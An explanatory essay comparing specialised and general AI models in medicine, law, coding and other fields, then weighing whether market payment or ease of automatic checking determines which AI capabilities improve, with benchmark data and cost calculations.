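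The source of the questions may matter most. Feng and colleagues point out that the rival study took its physicians' questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system and used 12 graders from one institution. In both studies, the real-world questions came from users of the winning system. Doctors may bring different problems to each kind of product, so both results could be right. OpenEvidence's accuracy margin fell to 14 points on questions from HealthBench, a public test, so it kept an advantage on questions its users had not supplied. Neither result shows which system is better for patients, and Spichak, writing for the medical publisher JMIR, finds little independent evidence on that.

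A specialised clinical product can be built entirely from general models. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the models in Doctorina, which questions patients and recommends what to do next. OpenAI's o3 acts as the doctor, GPT-5 reads attachments and writes the final recommendation, GPT-5 mini translates and follows up, and o3-mini finds references. The company itself divided the tasks among the models, wrote their instructions and built the software that connects them.

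### Legal products

Legal research products have a smaller lead over general systems. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. All four were more accurate than the lawyers it compared them with, and they finished within four points of one another (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). The legal products averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources, which matters to lawyers who have to check every citation. The market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the best legal products may have a larger advantage.

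The results for Chinese legal models resemble those for medical models. In *LexRubric* (2026), leading general models beat most legal models, though many of the legal models were older. But LegalOne-8B, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 65% and beat several general models.

Fair comparisons between specialised and general systems are hard to make. *Thomson* (2026) had legal experts compare its legal model's answers with those of leading general models on 3,035 tasks, without telling them which system wrote each answer. The model's specialised legal tools were removed because its rivals had nothing similar, leaving it only a search of Reuters news. This made the test a better measure of the model itself but less informative about the product a law firm would buy.

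### A coding model adapted for one product

The clearest price comparison is in programming. *Cursor's Composer 2.5*, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis on May 20, 2026, reports results for the successor to Cursor's Composer 2. The model's score is the average of three tests, which cover difficult software repairs, work in a command-line terminal and questions about existing code.

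| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest setting | 66 | $4.10 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 65 | $4.82 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | 62 | $0.44 |
| Composer 2.5 standard | 62 | $0.07 |

The general models scored slightly higher than the specialist but cost far more. Claude scored four points higher than standard Composer 2.5 at almost 60 times the cost. Even at medium settings, general models cost between $1.24 and $2.21 a task.

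Composer 2.5 is also an adapted general model. Like Composer 2, it started as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, though Cursor says about 85% of the total computing power went into its own additional training. Scores on a mid-2026 version of CursorBench, Cursor's internal test, give some idea of what that training achieved. Kimi K2.5 scored 31.9% at $0.87 a task, and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% at $0.55. The best general model, Claude Fable 5 at its highest setting, scored 72.9% at $18.02.

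The test uses the same kind of work that Cursor trained Composer to do, so it probably overstates the model's quality. Still, specialisation appears to have mainly improved quality rather than lowered the price. Kimi, the base model, was already cheap, and choosing it accounts for most of the price difference between Composer and the leading general models.

Prices also depend on business strategy. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while relying on their models, which limited its freedom to set prices. A company in that position might accept a thin profit on its own model, so we can't infer the model's exact running cost from the price of $0.07 a task.

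Cursor then released a broader model, Grok 4.5, in July 2026 with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which had acquired Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the first model the company had built for more than software engineering, and says that the training mixture deliberately included science, research papers and other office work. Grok 4.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $0.50 and $2.50 for standard Composer 2.5. Cursor kept selling the smaller, specialised Composer and promised new models of its size, so it evidently sees a market for both.

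### Distillation and routing

Developers can build broad models and still give customers narrow ones. One method is distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs. A developer might collect 100,000 typical requests, have the large model answer them, discard the answers that fail a check and train the small model to reproduce the rest.

Some developers also train the small model to match the probabilities that the large one gives to each possible next word. Suppose that after "the client may" the large model gives "terminate" a probability of 60%, "cancel" 35% and "sing" almost nothing. The small model learns more from these probabilities than from the large model's final choice alone, because it also learns that "cancel" would have been nearly as good as "terminate".

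The small model has to copy only the abilities its users need, which makes it cheap to run. It may get worse at other tasks, as Huan and colleagues' imitation-trained model did at coding, but that might not matter to a company that sells only a mathematics tutor.

Routing here means sending each request to a suitable model, not dividing work among sub-networks inside one model. Doctorina assigns each role to a fixed model. Cursor's agent swarms, large groups of AI agents that work on one project, divide work by difficulty. An expensive model splits the project into pieces, and cheaper models do most of the work on each.

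*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a test in which Cursor's agent swarms had to rebuild the database program SQLite in a different programming language, using only its documentation. Cursor measured the results with database tests that the agents had not seen. Some swarms used one model throughout, while others used a leading model to plan and a cheap one to carry out the plan. Quality was similar for every combination, but costs varied enormously. Cursor ran this experiment itself, on one program, and the tests made success unusually easy to measure.

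A firm can also try the cheap model first and send only the failures to the expensive one. Using the prices from May, suppose every task goes first to standard Composer 2.5, which fails 38% of the time. If the firm can detect every failure and passes those tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, the average cost is

$0.07 + 0.38 × $4.10 = $1.63

That is 60% less than sending everything to Claude. The firm should also complete at least as many tasks, because Claude still attempts everything Composer gets wrong. But the calculation assumes that the firm catches every failure. If it misses any, it passes bad work to customers.

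Both methods make narrow products weaker evidence of narrow development. A customer may use a small model that does one job, while its developer depends on a broad model to train it, plan its work or take over when it fails.

### Protein structure and driving

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold remains the best example of a specialised system that general language models have not replaced. It predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. It learned from protein structures measured in laboratories, and its design uses the geometry of molecules and similarities between related proteins. Ordinary text contains little of this information.

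Goldfeder and colleagues expect a broad system to match a specialist like AlphaFold only if it develops a specialised part of its own. But the two need not compete, because a general-purpose model can run AlphaFold, read the prediction and help a biologist plan the next experiment. AlphaFold itself has become broader. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

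Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, specialises for a different reason. Its system has to interpret data from cameras, radar and laser sensors and react within a fraction of a second, using computers in the car. A large model that takes several seconds to answer would be too slow, however much it knew about road law. But driving can also benefit from general training. In 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose Gemini.

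AlphaFold and Waymo are strong evidence that specialised systems can predict protein structures accurately and drive cars. They are weaker evidence that narrowness itself is an advantage, because few developers have tried to train a broad model on the same data and under the same constraints.

### When each kind wins

A specialised model is most likely to beat a general one when it can learn from data the general one lacks. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a system for sorting patients' online requests. The researchers trained MacBERT, a model with 0.1 billion parameters, on one hospital's data. It did better than a general model 70 times its size and a medical model called HuatuoGPT-II, neither of which had trained on that data. HuatuoGPT-II's medical training did not cover how this hospital sorted its requests. The researchers call the comparison uneven, but a hospital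 buying a system would also be comparing models with unequal access to its data.

Private data is a less secure advantage if it is text. A firm can put examples in a general model's prompt, as Medprompt did, or let the model search the firm's documents. Millions of sensor readings or molecular structures are much harder to provide that way.

A small model is worth adapting only if it handles enough requests for the savings to cover the cost of adapting it. Suppose a general model costs 4 cents a request, an adapted small one costs 0.2 cents, and adapting it costs $19,000. The firm saves 3.8 cents on each request, so it breaks even after 500,000 requests. A busy customer-service department might reach that number in a few months, while a small law firm might never reach it.

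The firm also has to break even before a better or cheaper general model appears. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it said typical workloads would cost about 40% less than on Opus 5 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). If the general model in our example became 40% cheaper, it would cost 2.4 cents a request. The small model would then save only 2.2 cents a request, and the firm would need about 860,000 requests to break even.

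General models can also catch up on quality. Moonshot's next general model, Kimi K2.6, scored 47.6% on CursorBench, closing half the gap between Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.5 without any of Cursor's training. A specialist developer can respond by adapting the newer model, but needs the money and staff to keep doing so. Many of the medical models in *BRIDGE* were still built on outdated base models.

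**Cost of error.** A small difference in quality can justify a large difference in price if mistakes are expensive. Treat the scores from May as success rates, so that Claude Opus 4.7 fails on 34% of tasks and Composer 2.5 on 38%. If each failure costs the firm an amount c, the two are equally good value when

$4.10 + 0.34c = $0.07 + 0.38c

This gives c = $101. Composer is the better buy if an engineer can spot and fix a failure in ten minutes, but Claude is better if a failure could take a bank's website offline.

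Legal work is often expensive. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports results on a test from the legal AI company Harvey. The test gives full credit only for completing a whole legal matter, and the best score rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. In a separate evaluation, the best general model without legal software met about 83% of the individual requirements. At that rate, a model would meet all of ten unrelated requirements only 16% of the time. Someone still has to find the mistakes, so a system that makes checking easier may be worth more than a slightly more accurate one. This favours legal and clinical products that cite better sources.

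By March 2026, lawyers and others had submitted AI-invented citations or statutes in more than 400 court cases worldwide, according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026). Most of the reported cases involved consumer chatbots rather than commercial legal research products. These counts don't measure the error rate of either, because far more people use chatbots, and people who pay for legal software may also be more likely to check its citations.

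## Whether payment or ease of checking decides what improves

A law firm that uses AI has to pay someone to check the work, and a developer that trains AI on legal work faces a similar expense because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Some work is much cheaper to score than other work, so AI systems may improve fastest at whatever a machine can score, regardless of what customers would pay for. This is the main alternative to the view that training effort follows payment. Programming fits both explanations because it is well paid and easy to score.

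### What makes a task checkable

Checkability is how easily and reliably a machine can check whether an answer is right. Karpathy calls it verifiability. In a November 2025 post, part of which Willison (2025) reproduces, he described it as the most predictive feature of a task in the new way of making software. He reasons that a model gets good at what it can practise. The task must be resettable, so the model can start again; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each attempt.

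Fixing a bug meets all these conditions because a training program can restore the faulty code, let the model try thousands of times and run the tests after each attempt. Negotiating a merger meets none of them, since nobody can rerun the negotiation, it takes months, and no program can check whether better terms were possible.

Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review*, which Willison quoted in December 2025, describes training on automatically checkable rewards as the major new stage in model training that year. Karpathy argues that this training makes abilities "spike" around checkable fields and leaves models jagged overall.

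The reliability of a check matters as much as its cost, especially when a task is hard. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at difficult problems and gets 50 right. A perfect checker rewards only those 50. A judge that is right 90% of the time rewards 45 of them, but also 95 of the 950 wrong answers, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to mistakes. If the model had got 500 right, the same judge would have rewarded 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones. An imperfect judge can therefore help a model improve an ability it mostly has, but is poorly suited to training it on work it can barely do.

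By 2026 Karpathy had added other causes. A rough formula appears in his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, which an AI model wrote from his talk and earlier posts and which he read before publishing:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The formula has no units, and its terms overlap, since developers presumably give more attention to abilities with more economic value. But because the terms are multiplied, the formula implies that a field with almost none of one ingredient will do badly however much it has of the others. The summary also advises founders to look for valuable, checkable fields that the leading developers have undertrained. If such fields exist, payment and ease of checking are not enough to improve an ability until somebody does the training.

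### Four kinds of work

Sorting work by the size of its market and by its checkability shows where the two explanations disagree.

| | Easy for a machine to check | Hard for a machine to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Large market** | Programming: very fast progress | Management, research judgement: slower progress, or little measurement |
| **Small market** | Research mathematics: very fast progress | Judging philosophical arguments: still worse than people |

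If payment matters more, abilities in the top row should improve faster than those in the bottom row. If ease of checking matters more, abilities in the left column should improve faster than those in the right. Both explanations predict rapid progress in programming and slow progress in philosophy.

Both predictions have held up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people when METR had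 them score philosophical arguments.

The timing of recent progress gives some support to the view that ease of checking decides what improves. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared trends before and after reasoning models appeared in 2024. On three of its four measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, reasoning models made an immediate jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Customers already wanted good programming help, so a sudden change in demand is a less likely cause than the new way these models were trained. However, developers also began using more computing power to answer each question at about the same time. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

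The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. Its results are easy to score, but Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. There was only about a year of earlier data for comparison, so a modest speed-up could have gone unnoticed. If the result is right, an ability can be easy to check and still fail to improve faster because developers haven't focused their training on it.

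### Research mathematics

Few customers buy proofs, but mathematics offers unusually good ways to check work. A program can compare a numerical answer with a known one, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult math problems. YesPress' *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine* describes how Epoch AI recruited professional mathematicians, including Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, to write questions that models would get wrong. Ono found this surprisingly hard. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030.

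Models also began solving problems whose answers nobody knew. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved the problem about the equations of fluid motion from the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such an achievement was about 2054.

In early October OpenAI released 372 more papers of AI-generated mathematics. One contains a slightly faster method of computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he expected their ideas to prove useful eventually. The Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson, a computer scientist, has little sympathy for the objection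 and points out that the group does not represent mathematicians as a whole. But a software company's customers would be unlikely to complain that nobody had asked for its product.

Mathematics is therefore the best evidence that ease of checking can produce rapid progress without a large market. It also suggests that a model that has practised on problems a machine can mark may become good at related work that is much harder to mark. The gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights was smaller than Todd had expected. A new proof has no answer key, and experts can take a long time to check one unless someone translates it into a formal language.

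AI may still have advanced unevenly within mathematics. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the product of mathematics was "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." A computer can check a theorem, but it has no similar test of whether a proof has helped anyone understand the subject. Aaronson treats it as uncertain whether mathematicians will understand the new ideas in the 372 papers. If AI supplies theorems much faster than explanations, that would be further evidence that ease of checking, rather than payment, decides what improves, since theorems and explanations would serve the same small market.

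### Well-paid work that is hard to score

The opposite test would be well-paid work that no program can mark. In 2025 METR went looking for differences between fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), using published scores from nine existing tests. It assumed that a model's chance of completing a task depends on the task's length t and the model's time horizon h:

P = σ(β × log₂(h/t))

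The S-shaped function σ turns the result into a probability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's typical value of 0.6 for β, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would have a 50% chance of success on a 100-minute task, 35% on a 200-minute task, and 80% on a task of about 20 minutes.

For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, METR estimated horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer visually, by clicking through websites and applications, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Much office work requires this ability, so its late start is hard to explain if payment decides what improves. On OSWorld, one of the tests, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined. A program can usually check whether a click has had the right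 effect, which may explain the fast growth. The horizons may have been so short because of poor tools and a lack of suitable training data.

The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate a horizon grows by about half in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. Driving is an enormous market, but it is difficult to practise. Nobody can reset a real crash, and serious mistakes are so rare that it takes many miles to establish a good score. This fits the explanation based on ease of checking, but the comparison is rough because METR had to use a different method for Tesla, and Tesla's software also has to run on a computer in the car.

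METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. This is only weak evidence against the view that payment decides what improves, because developers train models for whole kinds of work and have no reason to favour the higher-paying jobs within one kind.

METR's comparison barely covers the work that would best test the two explanations. METR notes that management and nursing, which it calls the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the tests mostly leave out. Tests also tend to cover tasks that are easy to score. The difficulty of scoring other work may hold back training on it, and also makes it hard to measure how far AI has fallen behind.

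GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, includes well-paid work that no simple program can check, so experts judge the results. GPT-5.2 did almost twice as well on it as GPT-5 had four months earlier. This is good evidence that a developer can improve a model at well-paid work without an automatic answer key. But each task comes with a clear brief and ends in a finished piece of work, such as a tax return, which makes it easier to judge than a year of managing people.

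The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, uses whole freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and game design. People judge whether a client would accept the result. At first, the best system completed only 2.5% of the projects to that standard. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is a poor guide to their present abilities. But it comes from the same few months as GPT-5.2's 70.9% on GDPval and the 40% on FrontierMath. Both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index cover paid work that people have to judge, so neither payment nor ease of checking explains the difference between their scores. The Remote Labor Index's projects may have been harder because they were long and involved several kinds of file.

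METR's November 2026 tests required more judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers assessed the designs. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that the researchers found none of the designs useful. But it reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Judgement had therefore improved, though from a low level. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

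### Paying to make work checkable

Payment and ease of checking can work together, because developers can, to some extent, pay to make tasks easier to check. Suppliers sell them copies of office software and marking schemes for legal work, which are used to score tasks that had no automatic score before.

Suppose a developer wants a model to make 500 attempts at each of 2,000 tasks, a million in all. Mechanize estimates the computing cost at $2,400 a task. The marking prices here are invented. In mathematics, a program marks each attempt for a tenth of a cent. In law, an expert could read each attempt for $50, or experts could write a marking scheme for each task at $1,000 and a second model could apply it for a cent an attempt.

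| Method of marking | Cost of marking | Computing power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program checks mathematics | $1,000 | $4.8 million | $4.8 million |
| Expert reads every legal answer | $50 million | $4.8 million | $54.8 million |
| Model applies experts' legal marking schemes | $2.0 million | $4.8 million | $6.8 million |

A developer that expected better legal work to bring in $20 million would pay for the marking schemes but not the expert readers. In this example, work that is hard to check is expensive to improve, but a large enough market can cover the expense. Writing marking schemes for a kind of work worth only $1 million would not be profitable.

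Training in the mathematics also costs $4.8 million, almost all of it for computing power. Even when answers are easy to check, somebody has to want the result enough to pay for the training. This is the main weakness of an explanation based on checkability alone. Likewise, in Epoch AI's view, Anthropic's earlier models, without focused investment in advanced mathematics, did not become exceptional at it, although Anthropic could check the answers as easily as anyone else.

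Marking schemes are also imperfect judges, and can reward an answer that mentions every required point but gives bad advice. They probably help most with work the model already does fairly well, which may be one reason models advanced faster on GDPval's well-defined tasks than at designing original tests.

### Developers as their own customers

AI companies employ some of the world's best-paid researchers, and any of these companies would gain a great deal from a model that could do the researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were increasing their use of coding agents faster than its other teams were. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run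 checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers were using up to $23,000 of agents' work a day.

This internal demand helps explain why developers train so hard for programming. It also makes the size of a market harder to judge, because an ability that earns nothing from the public may still be worth billions if it helps a company build its next model sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of that value. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most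 of the speed-up.

AI research is also a useful test because the same employer needs both work that is easy to check and work that is not. A developer can measure whether a program runs faster or a small model learns more from the same data. The choice of a research direction is much harder to score, since it may take years to prove right or wrong. OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If payment alone were enough to drive improvement, the AI abilities its researchers most need should have improved together.

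The evidence from inside OpenAI is more mixed. In November, the company followed its September report with a second one on where its agents' performance was uneven. Udinmwen reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks in inference, the work of running finished models efficiently. Those failures were in programming, which is supposed to have the advantages of both payment and easy checking. Automatic tests do not make a task easy, and they may miss faults in large systems.

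Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with predictions based on the same models' general test scores. At 80% reliability, the predicted task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's estimate and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to tests that favour work a machine can mark as a success or failure. Some of it may have other causes, such as tasks that nobody could have completed. METR also cautions, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its horizons are closer to what a new employee or contractor could do than to the daily work of someone who knows the job well. But a lack of payment does not easily explain a gap this large in work that developers value so highly.

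### Tests, prestige and data

Public tests can direct training effort even when no customer cares about the subject. A high score attracts press coverage, recruits and investors, and engineers like having a clear target. Karpathy's review mentions models trained to win votes on LM Arena, a public website where people compare answers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel cites a post by the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes benchmark improvements to billions of dollars as well as to larger models and clever research.

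Tests are also a biased sample of abilities. METR thinks researchers may choose fields where they expect progress within months, which would make AI progress across all fields look faster than it is. Epoch AI suspects that tests attract more attention when leading models do badly on them. FrontierMath had both features, since its problems were written to defeat current models and a program could mark the answers. Once such a test is popular, a poor score embarrasses a developer publicly, which is a reason to improve the ability whether or not it earns anything.

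The amount of available data may also affect which abilities improve. Programming and mathematics both have large written records of problems and solutions. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) stresses that people gave OpenAI's systems the open problems along with the history of human work on them. A good manager's daily decisions leave a much thinner record, and much of it is private. Experiments on transfer suggest that models improve most easily in fields that their pretraining covered well. Since fields with plenty of data are often easy to check too, data may explain some of the improvement that Karpathy attributes to checkability.

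### Whether mathematics is commercial after all

Someone who thinks payment is the main cause can reply that mathematics does have a market, because developers use it as advertising. Investors can be impressed by a company that produces a proof even if they have no use for the proof itself. Frank notes that both of OpenAI's announcements made headlines, and that some people took them as a sign that superintelligence was close. Mathematics is also especially persuasive to experts. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have accepted AI solving a Millennium Prize problem as a reason to panic.

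That is probably part of the explanation, but the advertisement works because people can check the result. A company could hardly win the same attention by announcing that its model had become a wiser manager, since nobody could confirm it. Ease of checking therefore helps create the commercial value as well as making training cheaper.

Training on mathematics may also be worth the expense because it improves other abilities, as the experiments on transfer suggest. This gives developers a good reason to include mathematics exercises, but a weaker reason to go on to problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, because practice on mostly hard problems helped less with easy programming.

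The payment view can account for all of this if publicity, reasoning and faster research count as forms of payment, but it then becomes very hard to refute, because developers rarely spend millions on something they expect to be worthless. A more useful version would have to use customers' current spending or a developer's own forecasts to predict which abilities will improve next. A prediction based on customers' spending would not have included mathematics.

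### Data that would separate the causes

Researchers could test the explanations together by measuring progress in many fields instead of four. If g is how fast a field improves, P is how much buyers pay for it and K is how checkable it is, a simple model is

g = a + bP + cK + dPK

Payment (P) and ease of checking (K) each equal 1 when high and 0 when low. Philosophy then improves at rate a, mathematics at a + c, well-paid work that is hard to check at a + b, and programming at a + b + c + d. The gap between mathematics and philosophy, c, is the effect of easy checking in a small market. The gap between well-paid, hard-to-check work and philosophy, b, is the effect of payment without easy checking. If d is large, payment and ease of checking reinforce each other, as they do when a rich market pays for marking schemes. The evidence so far suggests that c is large, but b could be anything from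 small to considerable, because so few tests follow hard-to-check work over time.

A comparison like this could still mistake the effect of data for the effect of checkability, so it would help to find cases where only one cause varies. For example, researchers could follow a field before and after someone invents a reliable automatic checker for it, while customers' spending stays about the same. They could also compare two developers with different customers on an ability that both can check equally easily.

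The most useful records would be developers' budgets for each field, compared with later gains in ability. If an extra $10 million raised ability in mathematics far more than in management, ease of checking or data would explain the difference. If both fields improved equally per dollar but mathematics had received more money, the question would be why the developer spent more on it. Developers presumably have much of this information, but if they published it, rivals could use it to decide where to spend.

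## Which capability gaps close, which last, and who bears them

Developers rarely publish what they spend on each ability, but outsiders can test which abilities a model still lacks. A capability gap can lie within one model, which may solve hard equations but retain nothing from yesterday's conversation. It can also lie between models, when one can do a task that another cannot, or between groups of users, when the same model works well for English speakers but badly for Fijian speakers. Customers can get around a gap between models by switching to the better one, but switching does not help if every model lacks the ability or handles their language badly.

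### An ability profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares two OpenAI models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. A score of 100% would count as AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical studies of human test scores.

Each broad ability has several parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is scored out of 10, with 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. To earn the adaptation point, a model must infer an unstated rule when the tester says only whether each guess was right. GPT-5 missed that point and 2 of the 4 points for induction, so it scored 7.

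| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models lost four points for retrieval because they often hallucinated, meaning that they stated invented facts as if they were true.

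The researchers deliberately left economic value out of their definition, so the profile is a check on the view that AI improves most at what customers pay for. It fits that view only loosely. Mathematics gained more than most abilities, although few customers buy it. Both models scored zero for storing memories, one of the largest gaps, and a lack of customers explains this poorly because an assistant that remembered last month's meetings would be worth a great deal to an office.

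Customers buy substitutes for memory. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into each request, and a developer can reduce invented answers by having the model search for documents first. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions". They consider pasting everything into each request inefficient and expensive, and think it fails for tasks that take days or weeks. A workaround that sells may also give developers less reason to close the underlying gap.

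The total doesn't show how much a missing ability matters. In an average, a high score in mathematics can make up for a low one in memory, but if the ten scores were multiplied together, as tasks are in Kremer's O-ring model, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes calculating the total under a range of assumptions about how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. It applied this method to 17 test scores for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models, and again found imbalances that a simple average had not shown.

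No full profile exists for the newest models. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. On Epoch AI's general capability index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but a single number doesn't show which abilities improved. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score higher than GPT-5 on the profile, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach human level on every ability.

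Todd also listed tasks that early 2026 models did worse than almost anyone, including managing a project for more than a couple of days, navigating visually, and dealing with people trying to cheat them. Parts of such lists go out of date quickly. By November, METR's longest time horizon, mostly for software tasks, exceeded three working days.

### A gap that closed without customers

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract visual puzzles made by the ARC Prize organisation, which checked that people with no training could solve every one. Models did badly on it at first but improved greatly within a year.

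| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Best entry in a public contest | 24% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |

The contest score comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro from *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, and the latest score from Green Flag Digital's *Top AI Models and LLM Leaderboards* (2026). The contest entry cost $0.20 a puzzle to run, compared with $15.72 for GPT-5.2 Pro, so the first two rows do not show that amateurs had better methods than OpenAI. The price had also fallen by August 2026, when Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 84.6% for $0.25 a puzzle.

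The official ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard lists the human score as 100%, which makes the gap between people and AI look larger than it was. Every puzzle was solvable by somebody, but a typical person would not solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the benchmark organisation's own technical report implies a human score of about 53%. By that standard, GPT-5.2 Pro had already caught up with people in December 2025.

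Few people need abstract puzzles solved at work, so demand from ordinary customers did not close this gap. Publicity, easily marked answers and general improvements in reasoning are likelier causes. It is also unclear how much the underlying ability improved. On ARC-AGI-3, the newer test of how quickly a system learns, the best score in August 2026 was only 30%.

### Gaps that customers want closed

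Hallucination has lasted much longer. Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which adds a point for each right answer, deducts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining to answer. Suppose one model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest, so it scores 60 − 40 = 20. Another model knows only 50 answers but declines the other 50 questions, so it scores 50. On an ordinary exam, which counts only right answers, the first model would win by 60 to 50.

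In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on this test. Its score was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, but most of the gain came from broader knowledge. It hallucinated only modestly less than GPT-5.4 and still more than the leading models. Lawyers whose court filings contained invented citations had good reason to pay for a model that hallucinated less. But many common tests give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a developer that trains for high scores on them has little reason to discourage guessing.

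Progress on memory is harder to judge because products now add it through a program outside the model, which stores past conversations and supplies the relevant parts when a user asks a question. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that such systems score 68% to 85% on LongMemEval, a test of memory across many chat sessions. But every answer on the test is something the user stated explicitly. A system could do well on it without learning how a particular manager makes decisions, which a good assistant picks up after a few months. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* identifies this kind of continual learning, together with visual processing, as the largest remaining challenge in the profile.

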